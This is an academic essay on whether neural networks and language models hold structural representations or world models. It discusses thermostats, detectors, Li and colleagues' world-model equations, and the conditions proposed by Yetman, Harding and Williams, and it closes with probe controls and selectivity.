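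(M) is also technically difficult to apply to a match, because it requires an intervention that changes X "and no other variable", and nobody can change the match without changing the vehicle or the target. Taken strictly, (M) would mean that no match ever causes anything, and that a key's fitting its lock never causes a door to open. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, considers a wider problem of this kind, where one property depends on others that realise it, as mental states are often thought to depend on brain states. He argues that the usual objections are mistaken about what to hold fixed, and that the dependent property can be a cause. It seems reasonable to treat a match the same way, holding fixed everything else that might affect success but not the vehicle and target themselves. Other philosophers have criticised Woodward's treatment, so this part of the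 account relies on a disputed theory.

Another rival explanation uses the vehicle and the target together. One can always work out the network's score from the circle and the line without mentioning the match. The reason to mention it is that it summarises what matters about the pair, though it could turn out to be a bad summary. Suppose nine in ten questions now concern pairs among stations C to F. Exchanging *a* and *b* still lowers X to 7/15, but the network still answers about 91% of questions correctly. Exchanging *c* and *d* also lowers X to 7/15, but the score falls to about 36%. These equal losses of correspondence have very different effects on the score because X gives every pair equal weight, even though the questions concern some pairs more often than others.

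One can repair the measure by weighting each pair by how often people ask about it, but the weights have to come from the task, before anyone sees the results. An experimenter who chose them afterwards, giving the most weight to the relations that turned out to affect the score, would be defining X in terms of Y. The thesis that X and Y rise and fall together would then be true of almost any network.

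Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) make a more damaging criticism in *Structural and indicator representations*. They observe that explaining success instead of action works just as well for a simple detector. A frog's visual system contains a cell that fires when a fly passes and makes the frog snap its tongue. If an experimenter makes the cell fire when there is no fly, the frog still snaps but catches nothing. The frog's success therefore depends on the correspondence between the cell and flies, even though its action depends on the cell. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's argument about maps applies equally to this cell, without requiring it to share a structure with anything.

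Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about this. The reply shows that a correspondence with the world can be a cause of success in addition to the vehicle, but not that the correspondence has to be structural. To establish that, one has to find out whether the relations within the vehicle make a difference, and Shea's version of the requirement is more explicit on this point. As Facchin explains, Shea thinks that a system exploits a structural correspondence only if its behaviour is sensitive to relations among the features of the vehicle. Shea imagines vervet monkeys with a different alarm call for each of three predators, where the taller the predator, the higher the pitch of the call. The monkeys respond to each call separately and take no account of which is higher, so the match between the order of pitches and the order of heights plays no part in how the calls save lives.

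The network that measures arcs is sensitive in the way Shea requires, because it must compare two points to answer a question. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish such cases from detectors differently, using the example of a thermostat and the idea that a system can control its model from within.

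## Whether a structural model differs from a set of detectors

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. When the strip bends far enough, it breaks an electrical contact and turns off the furnace. Philosophers usually call the strip a detector, meaning that if it represents anything, it does so only because each of its shapes reliably occurs at a certain temperature. But the strip also corresponds structurally to the temperature, since it bends more in a warmer room, and the thermostat seems to rely on this correspondence. The strip therefore also looks like a structural representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, concluded that there is no difference between detectors and structural representations.

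### Why every detector has a structure

Morgan compares two apparently rival theories of representation. According to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, one system represents another if it shares the other's structure, if causal links between them maintain the match, and if the match guides behaviour. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state represents a condition if it reliably indicates that condition and if evolution or learning has given it control over behaviour for that reason. Dretske doesn't mention structure, but Morgan points out that his conditions imply it, because whenever a detector's states vary reliably with something else, some mapping between the two preserves relations. The oil light on a car's dashboard is a measuring instrument just as the fuel gauge is, but it makes fewer distinctions because it has only two states.

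His main example is the body clock. Almost all organisms, including plants, have a biochemical clock with a cycle of about 24 hours, which daylight keeps in time. This clock is a representation by both Gallistel's definition and Dretske's. The Somalian cavefish has evolved without sunlight for millions of years. Its clock has a period of 47 hours and doesn't track anything outside the fish, so it meets neither definition.

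Nirshberg and Shapiro reach the same conclusion with a series of springs. The first stretches by a centimetre for every full gram hung from it, and doesn't move for anything in between. The next needs two grams for each centimetre, the next four, and so on, up to a spring that doesn't move until the load reaches 100 kilograms. This last spring is an on-off detector. The first clearly corresponds to weight, though a little coarsely, and the correspondence doesn't disappear at any point in the series. They conclude that detectors are a limiting case of structural representations. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, also classes maps and instruments together, arguing that structural representations are just analog ones, such as liquid thermometers.

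The springs show that a structure can be arbitrarily coarse, but not that anything uses the relations between a spring's states. Whether anything uses them can vary regardless of how many states there are.

### Scrambling the strip

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply to Morgan on this point. In a normal thermostat strip, the shape for 33 degrees is closer to the shape for 34 than to the shape for 17. They imagine altering the strip so that the shape for 33 is closer to the shape for 17. The thermostat will still work as long as 33 degrees produces a distinct shape and that shape puts the furnace in the right state. Each shape needs the right cause and the right effect, but its resemblance to the other shapes doesn't matter, whereas a street map scrambled in this way would be useless.

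Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, applies the same test to a cricket that listens for bats. Suppose a cell in its ear fires 50 times faster when it picks up a bat's ultrasound than when it doesn't. If a drug raised the ratio to 100, but the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often. The same may be true of a cell that responds to light in many gradations. One could describe it completely by listing each firing rate with the brightness that produces that rate and the rate's effect on the next cells, without comparing one rate with another.

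The thermostat is a less clear example than Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest. If it is permanently set to 20 degrees, we can swap the strip's shapes for 25 and 35 degrees without harm, since the furnace should be off at both. But many thermostats have a dial that moves the contact. If someone turns the dial to 30, the altered strip will heat a room that is already at 35 degrees and leave a room at 25 without heat. The dial makes the order of the shapes matter, although the strip is the same piece of metal. An engineer could make the order irrelevant again by giving each shape a separate connection to the furnace for every dial setting. So to tell whether a system uses the relations between its states, we have to know how the rest of the system responds to those states, as well as what the states are.

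Nirshberg and Shapiro make a similar point about reading, but use it against the scrambling test. They imagine a four-by-four sheet of brain cells with only the middle four active, which looks like a square to an observer. If the same cells were in a single row or scattered, an observer would no longer see the square, but later processes could still recover it if they tracked which cell was which. If those processes treated "above" as a diagonal direction, the original pattern would depict a diamond. They suggest that the states of the scrambled strip may likewise still match the temperatures under whatever relations the thermostat uses.

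Nirshberg and Shapiro are right that the visible relations may not be the ones that count. Artiga gives a similar example. In the first visual area of the cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so the area looks like a map. But the layout may exist only because short connections save energy. If so, we could move the cells without affecting sight, as long as we kept their connections. However, Nirshberg and Shapiro can't assume that the thermostat always uses some relation. If each shape has its own separate connection to the furnace, any relation we define between the shapes to copy the order of temperatures is as empty as the one between the six mugs.

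They concede this in the case of Shea's vervet monkeys, agreeing that the alarm calls taken together are not a structural representation because the monkeys make no use of the relations between them. They maintain only that each call is a structural representation by itself, since its presence or absence corresponds to the presence or absence of a predator. The remaining disagreement is about what to call a single detector, and it doesn't affect the distinction between a set of states whose relations the system uses and a set whose relations it doesn't.

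### Control from within

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second reply to Morgan is that detectors and structural representations differ in what drives their states. A detector works like someone who has walked a route across a city many times and whose turns are simply reactions to what she passes, such as turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A structural representation works like someone who has never been to the city and follows satellite navigation. Her turns also depend on what happens inside the device, which stores a map and makes predictions.

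A process that runs partly from within can also run when its target is absent. Someone can use a digital map to consider a route she will never take, and a trip that never happens can't cause anything in the map. In such offline use, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe it, the system changes the representation from within, another part of the system uses the result, and the result is useful to the extent that the internal process resembles what would really have happened. For instance, before a rat runs along a path, its place cells may fire in the order it would pass the corresponding places. Perhaps the rat compares possible routes this way and picks the shortest.

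They don't think internal control is sufficient, because a process could be internally controlled and resemble nothing in the world. Internal control is also compatible with sensory input. A model that never received any input would gradually stop matching the world, so they expect real systems to combine a model with detectors that correct it.

The body clock is a problem for this reply as well. Artiga notes that it may keep good time for days without outside input, so something Dretske would count as an indicator can also run on its own. Morgan adds that many defenders of structural representation have never required offline use. One of William Ramsey's own examples is a toy car that follows an S-shaped road because a rudder inside it follows an S-shaped groove. The rudder moves along the groove only when the car moves, so the groove is not used offline.

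Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could accept that the clock is a structural representation. They already attribute one to an imaginary system that has no senses but whose internal states keep pace with its surroundings. They would then have to allow that plants have structural representations too. Ramsey has told Morgan that plants' clocks might qualify, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect a continuum from very simple cases to human reasoning.

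A plant's internal clock can keep running in the dark, but it goes through the hours in their usual order at roughly their usual pace. The plant presumably can't set it forward to predict conditions on a future evening. A person planning a trip with a map, by contrast, can start from any street and try several routes. Running without input and being able to explore possibilities are therefore different criteria, and evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second.

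### Five definitions

Artiga thinks the two sides partly misunderstand each other, because "exploiting a structural correspondence" can mean several things. He distinguishes five definitions, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Requirement added | Example that meets it | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system uses its states successfully | A cricket's bat detector | A correspondence that no system uses |
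| The system also uses relations between the states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar | A cricket's bat detector |
| Some component responds to those relations | Brain cells that fire in step when a colour and a shape belong to one object | Probably the bee's link |
| The system performs varied mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of the present scene with a remembered one, to find food | Probably the cells that fire in step |
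| The system can use the states offline | A rat's place cells | The insect's comparison |

Two connected detectors may be enough to meet the second definition, as the bee example shows. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the local bees learn to look for nectar in pink flowers. Once the paint has gone, they will do worse than bees that learned from a field of sunflowers to look in yellow ones, because the link they learned between pink and nectar doesn't match any lasting connection in the world. So a bee's success depends partly on how its internal states for colour and nectar are related.

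Artiga uses the list to argue against the idea that exploiting a structure is what makes something a clear case of representation. On the lenient definitions, simple detectors or pairs of detectors qualify. On the strict ones, the added requirements alone may explain why a system is a clear case. A system that can plan for absent situations looks like a clear case because it can plan. Its use of a correspondence doesn't set it apart, since the cricket uses one too. He also doubts that the added features tend to occur together, as they should if they defined a natural category.

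A defender can answer that planning with a model succeeds only if the model's changes match those in the world, so the correspondence helps explain the planning. Artiga accepts that correspondences help cause success, and questions only whether this is why they count as representations. His doubt about natural categories matters less for judging a network. If a network can have some of the features without the others, that is a good reason to test for each one separately.

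Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, uses Gładziejewski's demanding definition of a structural representation, which requires a structure to resemble its target, guide action, be able to work apart from its target, and allow the system to detect errors. He argues that all detectors meet the first two conditions and that some meet all four. Since he regards detectors as mere links in a causal chain, like the firing pin of a gun, he concludes that structural representations aren't representations either. He compares them to capacitors, which store charge in a circuit. Nirshberg and Shapiro also treat the two alike, but they think that if structural representations count as representations, detectors do too.

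However, if only some detectors meet all four conditions, the conditions still separate those detectors from the rest. One could equally conclude that those few are models mislabeled as detectors. Facchin's argument gives more reason to question the use of the word "representation" than to doubt that the systems work differently.

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition* (2021), also object to the word "representation". They doubt that a structural correspondence gives a state content, meaning that the state can be right or wrong about its target. For example, a key that doesn't fit a lock isn't mistaken about the lock. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can reply that a mechanism's function provides a standard for judging the match good or bad. That seems true, but a heart can also fail at its function without being wrong about anything. Someone who shares the doubt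 can still investigate whether a network uses a structural correspondence, but should hesitate to call the network's state a representation.

### Nine detectors and a board

Suppose a network only has to name an empty square in noughts and crosses. One layer has nine units, one for each square. When a square is occupied, its unit is active and stops the network from choosing that square, so the network never makes an illegal move. A probe can identify the occupied squares perfectly, and if an experimenter switches on the unit for an empty centre square, the network will avoid the centre. But the network doesn't use the fact that the centre lies between two corners, and it would do just as well if the squares were laid out in a row.

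If the distinction between models and detectors holds, this network has nine detectors and no model of the board. On Morgan's view, the nine units may be enough, since they vary with the board, causal links keep them matched to it, and that match guides the network's moves. Nirshberg and Shapiro would say that each unit structurally represents its own square. But their reasoning about the monkeys implies that the nine units together would not structurally represent the board.

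A network that plays to win has to combine information from several squares. Suppose its units also distinguish crosses from noughts, and a later layer has a separate unit for each way of completing a line, which makes 24 units for eight lines with three possible gaps in each. If we lay the squares out in a row and count only neighbouring squares as a line, the network will often make moves to complete lines that no longer exist. Its success depends on a match between its connections and the lines on the board, much as the bee's depends on its link between yellow and nectar. This arguably satisfies Artiga's second definition. But the match is in the weights, not in the activations that a probe examines, and no component responds to the fact that two squares share a connection, as the third definition would require.

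Another network might represent the nine squares with activations whose distances from one another match those on the grid, and use a single operation to check whether any three lie in a straight line. Distorting those distances would make the network play worse, even if every square could still be read perfectly from the activations. Artiga thinks claims about structural representation in neural networks need evidence that performance gets worse when the relations between states match the world less well, while each state still corresponds to its own part of the world.

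## Stating the claim: which world, which activations, which task

Before anyone can collect the evidence Artiga asks for, someone has to state exactly what the network is supposed to represent, and with what. "The network has a map of the ring line" is too vague to test. A testable version has five parts:

- Target: the six stations, related by the travel times between them.
- Vehicle: the activations at the fourth layer for each station's name.
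- Mapping: each station goes to its own point in those activations, and six degrees of arc between two points correspond to one minute of travel.
- Task: answering questions about travel times, with every pair of stations equally likely to come up.
- Standard of success: the share of answers that agree with how long the trains actually take.

An experimenter who fills in these parts after seeing the results can make almost any result look good. If the network has forty layers, she can try them all and report the one that worked. If the network gets the times wrong, she can decide that its real task was to put the stations in order.

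Although the standard of success looks like a formality here, it is the hardest part of the claim to settle for a language model that has only read about trains.

### Two routes from the world to the model

Li and colleagues offer a template for such claims. Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment (positive or negative) as accurately as the best systems of the time. The table defines their symbols, which differ from those used so far for the ring line.

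| Symbol | Meaning | For the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world | The reviewers and their feelings |
| α | The process by which the world produces data | Writing and collecting reviews |
| *X* | The network's input | The text of a review |
| *f*₁ | The first part of the network's computation | Everything up to the chosen neurons |
| *Z* | The activations under study | The neurons' activations |
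| *f*₂ | The rest of the computation | Everything after those neurons |
| *Y* | The network's output | The next character |
| *M* | A simplified model of the world | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | The function from the world to the model | People's labels for sentiment |
| *g* | The probe, from activations to the model | Reading one neuron |
| *A* | Some aspect of the output | The sentiment of the text the network writes |
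| *h* | The function that extracts that aspect | People's judgement of that text |
| φ₂ | The function from the model to that aspect | Positive goes to positive, negative to negative |

Suppose a customer hates her new kettle. She writes a review, the network processes the text, and the probe reads the neuron. That is one route from the world to *M*. The other route is direct, since people can simply label her feelings as negative. The activations contain a world model if both routes arrive at the same place for every state of the world *w*:

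φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

Without further restrictions, this equation is as easy to satisfy as the match between stations and mugs, since one could choose any *g* and define φ₁ to fit. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The class for *g* might be linear functions, or readings of a single neuron. The class for φ₁ might be functions a person can readily understand and judge, although Li and colleagues admit that this is vague.

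Real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so a good approximation is enough. Researchers should also decide beforehand how good it has to be. Li and colleagues think that a match well above chance, though far from perfect, is reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorise surface statistics. But they point out that such a network may be combining a world model with rules of thumb.

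A transformer has a separate running total for every word or word fragment in the input. *Z* has to include the totals at all these positions, taken after the layer has added to them, to cut the network in two. Otherwise information can reach the output without passing through *Z*.

In the sentiment example, the labelers read the reviews but never meet the reviewers, so their labels are a function of *X*. If a shop pays a customer to praise a kettle she hates, they will label her review as positive, and the neuron's activation will presumably match their label. This is a mistake only if the claim is about her feelings rather than the tone of her text.

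### Learned, emergent, causal and local

Even with simple functions, the equation can hold in uninteresting cases, because the probe may recover something that could be read directly from the input. Li and colleagues call a world model learned only if no simple function *k* satisfies *k*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*)) for all inputs *x*.

Inputs often contain more information about the world than one would expect. For example, a table of how often words appear near one another already contains a rough linear model of many facts about society and geography. So Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes could recover the locations of places from language models was not by itself evidence that the models had learned the geography. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens provides another example. If a system has *n* changing quantities and we record just one number at each step, then under mild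 conditions 2*n* + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. For a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and speed, five readings are enough. A network that receives such readings doesn't have to discover the hidden quantities, since its input already contains them.

The strictness of the condition depends on which functions count as simple. For the sentiment neuron, the probe reads one neuron, so the strict counterpart is a *k* that reads one character of the review. No single character reveals the sentiment, so the neuron passes easily. It passes less clearly if *k* may also add up weighted word counts, with "love" counted as positive and "broken" as negative, because such a sum can also predict sentiment fairly well. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest replacing *f*₁ with a random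 function. If no simple probe succeeds on the random activations, the network's own computation probably accounts for the original probe's success.

A world model is emergent if no simple function of the output recovers it either. A network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative has to compute sentiment, so we should expect to find it one layer before the output. Radford's network only had to predict the next character, which isn't enough to tell how the reviewer felt.

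The causal condition connects the model to what the network does. In its strongest form, which Li and colleagues call causally complete, *M* determines the entire output, so *f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)) for all activations *z*. They think this may be attainable for networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition, but doubt that anyone will find a complete model of the world in ChatGPT. The weaker form requires *M* to determine only some aspect of the output that varies:

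*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)).

Radford and colleagues tested something like this by fixing the neuron's value while the network generated text. The network produced negative reviews when the value was zero and positive reviews when it was one. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so the model is causal but incomplete. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

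Whether this equation holds can depend on which activations it covers. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses network with an unused copy of the board looks up the best reply in a table using its list of moves. The best reply depends only on the board, so we can predict it perfectly from the unused copy, and the equation holds in every game the network could play. It fails only when an experimenter changes the copy and leaves the list of moves alone, which creates activations that no game would produce. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations outside the usual range.

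Finally, a world model may be local, meaning that the equations hold only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues mention a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. Its activations tracked the state of that domain, but nobody had evidence that they did anything similar for other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A claim should therefore specify its range, such as product reviews or questions about one railway line.

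### What a network can satisfy without using relations

The sentiment neuron seems to meet the definition, but it may be only a detector. Radford and colleagues fixed it at two values, and an experiment with two settings can't show whether the rest of the network uses the relations between settings, such as mild annoyance lying between delight and fury.

Li and colleagues informally describe a world model as a homomorphic image of the data-generating process, meaning a simplified copy that preserves certain relations. A linear probe preserves some relations, since it maps the midpoint between two activations to the midpoint between the corresponding states in *M*. But this is a fact about the probe, and *f*₂ could still respond to each state separately, as the vervet monkeys respond to each alarm call. Anyone claiming a structural world model has to add the relations to the template and specify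 which later computation depends on them.

The definition also doesn't require *A*, the aspect of the output, to be correct. A network that reliably recommended the slowest train could still have a causal world model of the timetable. Because the definition leaves out the effects of actions, a claim that the network reasons with its model requires a further equation, like the one that related a ride around the ring line to a turn of the circle.

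### Yetman's and Harding's conditions

Yetman is one of two philosophers who have proposed conditions for representation specifically in language models. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman asks whether these systems process representations or merely look up memorised patterns. On this account, an internal state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if four conditions hold: (1) *R* carries information about *z*; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) doing so enables robust behaviour related to *z*, meaning behaviour that minor changes in circumstances don't disrupt; and (4) *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

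Information here has its technical meaning. It is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *z*:

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a question is equally likely to concern any of the six stations, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Suppose the activations reveal only whether the station is one of A to C or one of D to F. Three candidates remain, the entropy falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the activations carry one bit of information.

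Exploiting information requires using the information itself, not only the object that carries it. In Yetman's example, someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit what it shows about the streets. The fourth condition limits what the map represents. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner does nothing related to ink.

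*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a given task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb, but that explanation makes sense only if some internal state can be wrong about a word's part of speech.

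The two accounts overlap on information, and Harding's use criterion plays much the same role as Yetman's last three conditions. They disagree about tasks. Harding's criteria determine whether a network represents something for the purposes of one task. Yetman objects that this leaves out much of what makes representations useful in explanations. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. We can accommodate both accounts by choosing a task that covers a suitable range of cases. For example, "Answer questions about all fifteen pairs of stations" is a single task, and a network can't do well at it just by memorising the time from B to F.

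Whether a model's behaviour counts as robust also depends on the range of inputs we choose. Yetman discusses an experiment in which BERT was tested on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT used a shortcut: it answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. By that rule, "the lawyer called the doctor" follows from "the doctor called the lawyer". The shortcut works on many common tests but fails badly on tests designed to expose it, so we can't call BERT's behaviour robust or fragile without specifying which sentences we mean.

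Yetman also rejects Harding and Shea's idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no map. This is a good objection to requiring success every time, but it is less effective against Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who hold that a representation has a function it can fail to perform, as a heart can. The map's makers intended it for navigation, however this driver uses it. A layer of activations has no such maker, and if it has never helped the network succeed at anything, it is hard to see what would make it a map of one thing rather than another.

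Neither account requires representations to be structural. Yetman counts both correlations and structural correspondences as ways of carrying information, and a simple detector can satisfy all four conditions. Yetman concludes that some of the behaviour of Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, depends on representations. This doesn't establish whether they represent the board structurally.

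A claim should also name the most plausible rival to its target. For language models in general, the obvious rival to any fact about the world is a fact about how people write. Another case in Yetman's paper shows why this matters. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. On six sets of statements, the probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently found something that tracks truth in plain assertions but not in negated ones.

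### An octopus on a telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, such as text, can't learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

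Their argument relies on a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

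The story no longer predicts behaviour well. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they got the answer "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do far better, but their training included more than raw text, so their success doesn't refute an argument about systems that learn from form alone. Good answers also can't settle what a network represents, for the same reasons that Blockhead's conversation doesn't make it intelligent.

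Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, observes that the story is most persuasive if representing coconuts requires some causal or informational link to coconuts. Structural correspondence might provide another way to represent things. If the relations between a network's activations for colour words match the relations between colours, perhaps the network can represent colours without having seen any. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest but statistically significant match of this kind.

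But Williams doesn't think the match is enough. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect how the colours are related. A network that has learned these patterns will therefore also correspond to the colours, just as a copy of a photograph resembles the person in it. The network may be exploiting only its correspondence to the text, and its match to the colours may be a side effect.

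Williams asks which of two structures explains the network's performance when its activations match both. This differs from Li and colleagues' question of whether the world model is learned, meaning that the network needed nontrivial computation to extract the structure from its input.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams divides the question of exploitation in two. The first part, causal sensitivity, is Shea's requirement that later processing respond to the relations between activations. His example of a relation that fails is a difference in colour between neurons. Even if such differences existed and happened to correspond to something in the world, no process in the brain takes them as input. Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in language models in an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, where adding the same vector to the activations for different countries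 often pushed the model towards naming their capitals. He warns that sensitivity to this relation doesn't imply sensitivity to others, such as distance.

The second part, success relevance, is Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's requirement that the match with the target contribute to success. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its own states, the asteroids don't affect how well the frog catches flies.

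To judge success relevance, we have to know what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing "Warsaw". A language model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". Neither the network nor the text has changed. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it does as well as before if its task is to predict what people will write.

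Williams uses the network's training history to decide between these tasks. The idea comes from theories of biological function. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and the habit persists because those things have usually been food. So the frog's task is to catch food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has failed at it. Similarly, a network's task depends on what its training rewarded.

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next word. Pre-training favours a false continuation if it is the most likely one, and Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of predicting text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, often for how helpful, honest and harmless they are, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that answers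 persist under this training because of what they mean, including whether they are true, so a model trained this way can have the task of getting facts right.

A model's task alone doesn't determine what the model represents. A model that only predicts text might do so by representing the world the text describes. For example, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes. Or it might represent only patterns in how people use the names.

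Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Word patterns in text sometimes don't match the facts. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. An experimenter could adjust the activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Performance means predicting text for a model with only pre-training, and giving true answers for one also trained on people's ratings.

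The ring line shows why even success at predicting text could depend on representing the world accurately. Suppose passengers usually write down the wrong time for three of the fifteen pairs of stations. A network might measure arcs on an accurate circle and then correct its answers for these mistakes. If we moved the points on its circle to fit the mistakes, it would correct for them twice, and its predictions of what passengers write would get worse. The same change would improve the predictions of a network that relied directly on the written times.

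Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to such an experiment, as Williams recounts. They pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. Pushing them away made two language models considerably worse at naming the country a city is in. Williams thinks the experimenters should have scored the models on probable answers rather than true ones, because both models had only been trained to predict text. He also notes that they didn't test whether disturbing a match between the activations and word patterns would have done as much damage.

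He concludes that being confined to text does not, in principle, stop a language model from exploiting a correspondence with the world. Whether any model does so, and for which parts of the world, is an empirical question.

### Do ratings track the world?

The weakest step in this argument is the contrast between the two kinds of training. Human feedback directly rewards agreement with what raters believe. In Williams's own example, the news from Poland hasn't spread. A rater who hasn't heard it will prefer "Warsaw" too, so human feedback would reward the outdated answer just as pre-training does.

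Williams could reply that raters mostly believe "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital, so the facts still help explain why the answer persists. But people also mostly wrote "Warsaw" for that reason, so if the facts can influence a network through raters' beliefs, they can also influence it through what people write. The two stages then differ only in degree. The difference is largest when raters check answers before scoring them, or when the reward comes from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs.

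Harding questions whether training history should be used to set the task at all. Models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it isn't clear which one sets the task. They also pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Often we want to explain performance that nobody trained the model for. Harding therefore stipulates the task, and Williams notes that the two of them differ on this point.

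Williams's view also implies that what a model's activations represent might change even when its computation doesn't. Suppose a model already gives the answers raters prefer about capitals, so feedback changes neither the relevant weights nor the computation that produces "Warsaw". If the feedback still changes the model's task, the same activations might now represent Poland, where before they represented only text about it. Anyone who wants representation to explain how a network works will find this hard to accept, though people who explain biological functions by their history accept similar results about hearts.

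In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, by contrast, Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define, and doesn't directly represent the world. This claim is about the whole model, in the sense in which scientists' models represent things, and it is compatible with there being a map in the activations. A map of the railway may well help a network built to produce appropriate answers about trains.

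Harding's approach is more practical for testing a claim. An experimenter can score the same interventions twice, once against the trains and once against what people write about them, and report both results. Neither score settles what the activations are about, but together they show whether each kind of success depends on matching the railway or matching what people write. This works only if the test includes cases where the two standards differ, as they do for three pairs of stations on the ring line. If passengers always wrote down the correct times, intervening on the circle would always affect both scores equally, and the results would fit a claim about the railway and a claim about what passengers write equally well.

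## Testing whether decoded information is used

Suppose a probe recovers each station's place on the ring line from a network's activations. Before intervening on those activations, an experimenter should check whether the probe could have done as well by memorising labels, by reading an untrained network, or by reading the input directly. These checks take little effort, and some claims fail them, which makes the intervention unnecessary.

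### Controls on the probe

A probe that sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on can score well by learning a list. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), the probe recognises the word "walk" in the activations and answers "verb", whatever job the word is doing in the sentence. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

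selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only two percentage points, and it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than flexible probes with similar accuracy.

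Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the random-label task on a network with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially for every probing method tested. Success on random labels therefore depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, not only on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "walk" can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be easier than the task it is supposed to match.

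It makes sense to design the random labels around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave every activation at a given position the same random label, because the probes might only have been detecting how far along the model was in its written reasoning. On the ring line, the probe might only be recognising the six station names. A linear probe with thousands of activations to work with can assign six names to any places, so its selectivity would be close to zero. Leaving two stations out when fitting the probe and checking where it places them would be more informative.

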